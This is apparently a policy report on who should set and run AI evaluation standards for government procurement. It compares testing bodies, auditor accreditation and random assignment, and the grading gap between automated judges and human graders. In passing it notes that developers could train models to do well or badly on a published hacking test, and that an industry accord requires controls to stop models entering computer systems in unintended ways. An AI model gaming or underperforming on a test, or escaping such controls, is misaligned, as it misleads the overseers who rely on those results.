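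Grading is more likely to become outdated than the mathematics. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, which had succeeded on 3.3% of projects according to human graders. It then tried the judge on two newer models. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders scored them at 6.25% and 8.3%. With a pass mark of 15%, both models would have passed under the automated judge and failed under human graders. The lasting document should therefore require a new comparison with human graders for each new generation of models.

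The publisher should not fix a measure of difficulty in the document either. On the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rates did not fall as the human time increased, so sorting those projects by how long they take a person would not have shown which were harder for the agents.

Some agents will work continuously, with no separate projects to sample. Harold Dodge designed a method for factories whose goods came off the line without forming lots. An inspector checks every unit until, for example, 50 in a row are good. The inspector then checks one in ten at random, and goes back to checking every unit after finding a defective one. Applied to an agent's actions, this rule would mean checking about 16% of them if 1% were wrong, and about 59% if 5% were wrong. The amount of checking adjusts to the agent's record without anyone having to write a new edition of a test.

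Dodge's method works only if the inspector can recognise a bad unit on sight. An agent's poor decision in the first week of a project may look reasonable until the work fails in the fourth, so the buyer would also have to grade a sample of finished projects.

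## Who would set the standard and run the tests?

No organisation is well placed to do all the work behind an AI evaluation standard. The US government's testing centre has no AI to sell, but it has little money and no permanent director. Industry consortia have expertise and can work quickly, but their members make the products being tested. Different bodies could do the four jobs involved: writing the method, keeping the test items, running the test, and deciding what to buy.

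### The four jobs under MIL-STD-105

The military did most of these jobs itself. The Department of Defense published the tables, although much of the theory came from Bell Laboratories, Columbia University and a British statistician. Military inspectors tested the goods until the mid-1950s, when the department handed most inspection to suppliers. The department's buyers set the AQL and decided whether to accept each lot. Nobody had to maintain a set of test items, because the samples were drawn from each delivery.

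Giving one department so many jobs did little harm because a supplier could check the result for itself. A developer that fails a hidden AI test can't check its result, so it has to trust whoever holds the test items.

A buyer that draws items from its own records, as the benefits agency does in the earlier examples, needs outsiders only for the method and perhaps the grading.

### A government testing centre

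The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the AI testing centre at NIST, is the obvious American candidate to write the method, since its mandate already includes guidelines and voluntary standards. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to develop ways of evaluating AI, as the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024) records. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The centre then took its present name.

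Developers already give the centre access that most outside testers lack. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that new agreements let the centre evaluate models before and after release. But buyers may learn little from this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, and that not every leading developer had signed one.

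The centre is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

Its leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the director's job after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The draft guidance that NIST opened for comment in November gave advice on method and did not assess any product.

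The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

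Both could happen, but a standard written into long contracts needs stability more than prominence. GSA's clause already allows tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and a new administration could define that phrase very differently. MIL-STD-105 was less exposed to this danger because it relied on probabilities, such as the chance of finding three bad lamps in a sample of 80, which don't depend on who is president.

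The government could reduce its workload by giving some of the jobs to outside organisations. When the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, it chose Scale AI as an independent evaluator. Scale said that the government creates benchmarks and independent organisations run the tests. For DualChem, the later chemistry benchmark, the roles were closer to the reverse, since Scale built the test and kept the data. Scale is not neutral, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in it in 2025.

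Another option is a federally funded research and development centre, a private non-profit organisation that does long-term research for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. It could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office and would have no commercial interest in the results, but Congress would still have to fund it.

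### A classified test

Trump chose a more secretive arrangement for testing whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. His June 2026 order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

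The order also called for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether its model meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models.

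There are good reasons for secrecy. A published set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. The NSA also knows more about real cyberattacks than most outside testers do.

The agencies kept the rules secret as well as the test items. In August, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was complete but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

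The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more specifically that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, because "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both. But no outsider has a guaranteed role in either decision.

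Suppose the classified benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, 30 of them broken, and the threshold is 60 successes. A model that can do 80% of the 70 working tasks scores only 56, so it does not receive the designation. An outside reviewer might find the broken tasks, which the agency that wrote them has already missed once.

The Federation wants existing federally funded research centres to act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. One of its candidates is the Institute for Defense Analyses, which in 1994 published Richter and Lorber's advice on replacing AQLs. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on developers for money. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The delay would be smallest if the assessor checked the tasks and threshold in advance instead of repeating the test on every model.

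The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage may have gaps because developers can refuse to take part. But developers may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. In June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again. TechTarget also questions whether the process will be voluntary for companies bidding for federal contracts.

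The designation identifies a model as a powerful hacking tool, which doesn't help ordinary buyers judge whether it suits their work. A benefits agency, for example, needs to know whether the model answers caseworkers correctly. Even the military would need other tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found that the Department of Defense lacked standardised, comprehensive benchmarks for the safety of the AI it buys.

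### A consortium of developers and users

MLCommons writes the method for its safety test AILuminate, keeps the private prompts and runs the official test. The buyer only has to choose a minimum grade. Members' engineers know how modern systems work, and membership fees fund the work, so no legislature has to approve a budget. MLCommons has also shown that it can replace tests quickly, through the regular rounds of its MLPerf speed tests.

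The problem is that members help write the test for their own products. This causes less trouble in MLPerf than it might, because entrants review each other's submissions and want to catch rivals that break the rules. They also compete on speed, so an easier test doesn't help all of them. But if a consortium that grades safety doubles the share of harmful answers it allows for a good grade, every member's product looks safer and no member has a reason to complain.

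Private standards bodies have rules to limit this. ANSI does not allow any one interest group to hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. On a committee of 30, AI developers could have at most ten seats, and users, testers and others would fill the rest. An agency that wanted to cite a consortium's test could require the consortium to keep the same balance, publish objections and allow appeals.

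Seats alone don't guarantee fair decisions. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the US National Electrical Code, a private standard that many local governments wrote into law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote against plastic conduit, which was rejected by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a finding that one of the steel companies had broken antitrust law. Large AI developers could use similar tactics to exclude a smaller rival, for example by requiring a test that only they could afford.

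### Companies policing themselves

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump published the two-page document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four steps:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
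2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

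This arrangement offers the deepest access. A company's own staff can examine a model during training, long before an outside customer sees it, and can stop a release without waiting for an agency. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump argued that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented the agreement as a start rather than the last measure the companies would take. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing advanced AI remain unanswered.

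The document creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mutual policing might work where one company's accident damages its rivals, but it works less well where the companies share an interest in avoiding an expensive test.

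A company can also ignore its own experts. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new board committee is supposed to hear such warnings, but it relies on the teams below to pass them on. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race can reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, so lawsuits may supply some of the legal pressure.

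The gap in enforcement has remained since the signing. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence would lead a new group including the vice president and the treasury secretary. Trump also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. ABC News reported that in early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

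Buyers face other problems besides the missing penalties. Each company can design its own controls for the outside auditor to assess, so two companies could pass their audits without giving their models the same task. Neither Mascellino nor Duball reports any rule about who chooses the auditor or what the auditor must publish.

### Accrediting the testers

Auditors and laboratories can also make mistakes, so a buyer needs a reason to trust them. In other industries, accreditation bodies inspect laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration. The laboratory has to show that its staff are competent, its methods suit their purpose, its equipment is reliable and commercial pressure doesn't affect its results. It also has to estimate the uncertainty in its measurements and keep enough records to trace how it reached a result. NIST requires this kind of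 accreditation for the private laboratories in its cryptographic programme.

Laboratories also compare their results on the same material. An accreditation body could send ten AI testing laboratories the same 500 stored answers and the same grading rules. If nine laboratories found between 18 and 23 failures and the tenth found 8, the tenth would have to explain the difference before it graded anything for a buyer.

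Accreditation covers particular tests. An inspector can check whether a laboratory follows a written method for sampling and grading answers about benefits, but can't readily check a general claim to be "competent in AI safety". Somebody therefore has to write the method before a laboratory can be accredited to use it. Accreditation also doesn't show that the method is worth using, since a laboratory could follow every step of a benchmark whose answer key is wrong.

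### A clearinghouse to assign and pay auditors

An accredited laboratory may still be lenient with a customer that chooses and pays it. Suppose one auditor catches every failure and another misses 40% of them. A system that actually fails 5% of tasks has a 23% chance of passing the 80-task plan with the strict auditor and a 57% chance with the lenient one. A developer that knows this will hire the lenient auditor. If a third party assigned one of the two at random, the chance of passing would be 40%, and the third party would eventually notice that one auditor passed far more systems than the other.

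The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The proposal goes further than the US system for auditing company accounts, in which an independent board supervises auditors but companies choose their own.

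A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such changes help. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the result doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. AI audits would also need rechecking, so the clearinghouse could have a second firm grade a sample of the same answers.

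The fees would be small for a leading developer. If six companies shared an annual cost of $60 million, each would pay $10 million, less than 0.05% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. A start-up could not afford an equal share, so the fees would have to depend on revenue or on the number of systems tested.

Since joining is optional, a developer that expects a poor result can stay out. Public buyers could change that by accepting only results from auditors assigned by the clearinghouse. Another proposal, in Tech Policy Press, would have a separately managed fund pay for assessments. The fund's rules would define who qualifies as an independent assessor and which methods assessors may use. Separate management also reduces the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money.

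The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that private auditors under federal oversight could therefore do more of the work. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. A White House that wanted to influence the results could pressure the people who accredit and assign the auditors, much as critics fear it could influence CAISI now. Congress could make this harder by guaranteeing the clearinghouse its fee income and requiring it to publish every assignment and result.

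### Accepting results from other countries

A developer that sells in 20 countries would rather take one test than 20. Britain, Canada and the United States made something like this possible for military goods by agreeing on the tables of ABC-STD-105. Accreditation bodies in many countries also inspect each other and recognise each other's accreditations of laboratories, so a German buyer can have some confidence in a test report from an accredited Korean laboratory.

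Recognising a laboratory does not oblige anyone to accept the products it tests. Governments need a separate agreement for that, such as the Common Criteria arrangement for the security of computer products, which has about 30 member countries. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. In 2014 the members limited automatic recognition to fairly basic evaluations, except for types of product whose detailed requirements they had written jointly. This suggests that countries will accept each other's results most readily when they have agreed on exactly what to test.

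AI testing has not got that far. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has shared guidance on method, but this does not commit its members to accept one another's results. Some results would also be hard to transfer. A chatbot that is safe in English may be less safe in French, which is why AILuminate grades each language separately. A test of political neutrality written for the United States may make little sense in Japan. Allies also can't rely on a classified score they aren't allowed to see.

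Recognizing another country's test results would be most useful when the correct answers are the same everywhere, as with questions about dangerous chemistry. It could also save the United States money, because American agencies could use the results of Britain's better-funded institute instead of paying to repeat the tests.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Independence | Who pays | Access to models | Speed |
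|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Has no product to sell, but is exposed to political pressure | Taxpayers | By agreement, before and after release | Limited by a small staff |
| Classified process | Doesn't rely on developers' money, but has no outside check | Taxpayers | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Has to fit within that period |
| Consortium | Members make the products it tests | Members and entrants | Enough to test finished products | Can replace tests within months |
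| Joint Commitment | Calls for an independent auditor, with no known rule on who chooses one | Companies | Deepest, including during training | Can keep pace with development |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral body assigns the auditors | Developers that opt in | Depends on developers opting in | Slow to set up, then depends on the number of auditors |

The people with the deepest access to a model work for its developer, so access conflicts with independence. This conflict matters most for dangerous abilities, which a tester may need to examine before the developer adds safeguards. It matters less for public buyers, because they care about the finished product. A laboratory can test that product with the same access as any customer, and an agency can require this access as a condition of sale.

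A procurement standard could therefore avoid the hardest disputes about access by dividing the work among several bodies. NIST or a balanced standards committee could publish the method. NIST already keeps test data secret for its evaluation programme and could do the same for a chatbot test. Accredited laboratories, assigned at random, could run the test. Each agency would still decide what score to require and what to buy.

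The government has become a bottleneck in cryptographic validation, and it would also have to avoid becoming one here. A laboratory could run and grade the benefits agency's 132-question test in a few days. Officials could let the result take effect immediately and recheck a random sample of reports afterwards. The developer would then not have to wait for officials, and the laboratory would not know in advance which of its reports they would check.
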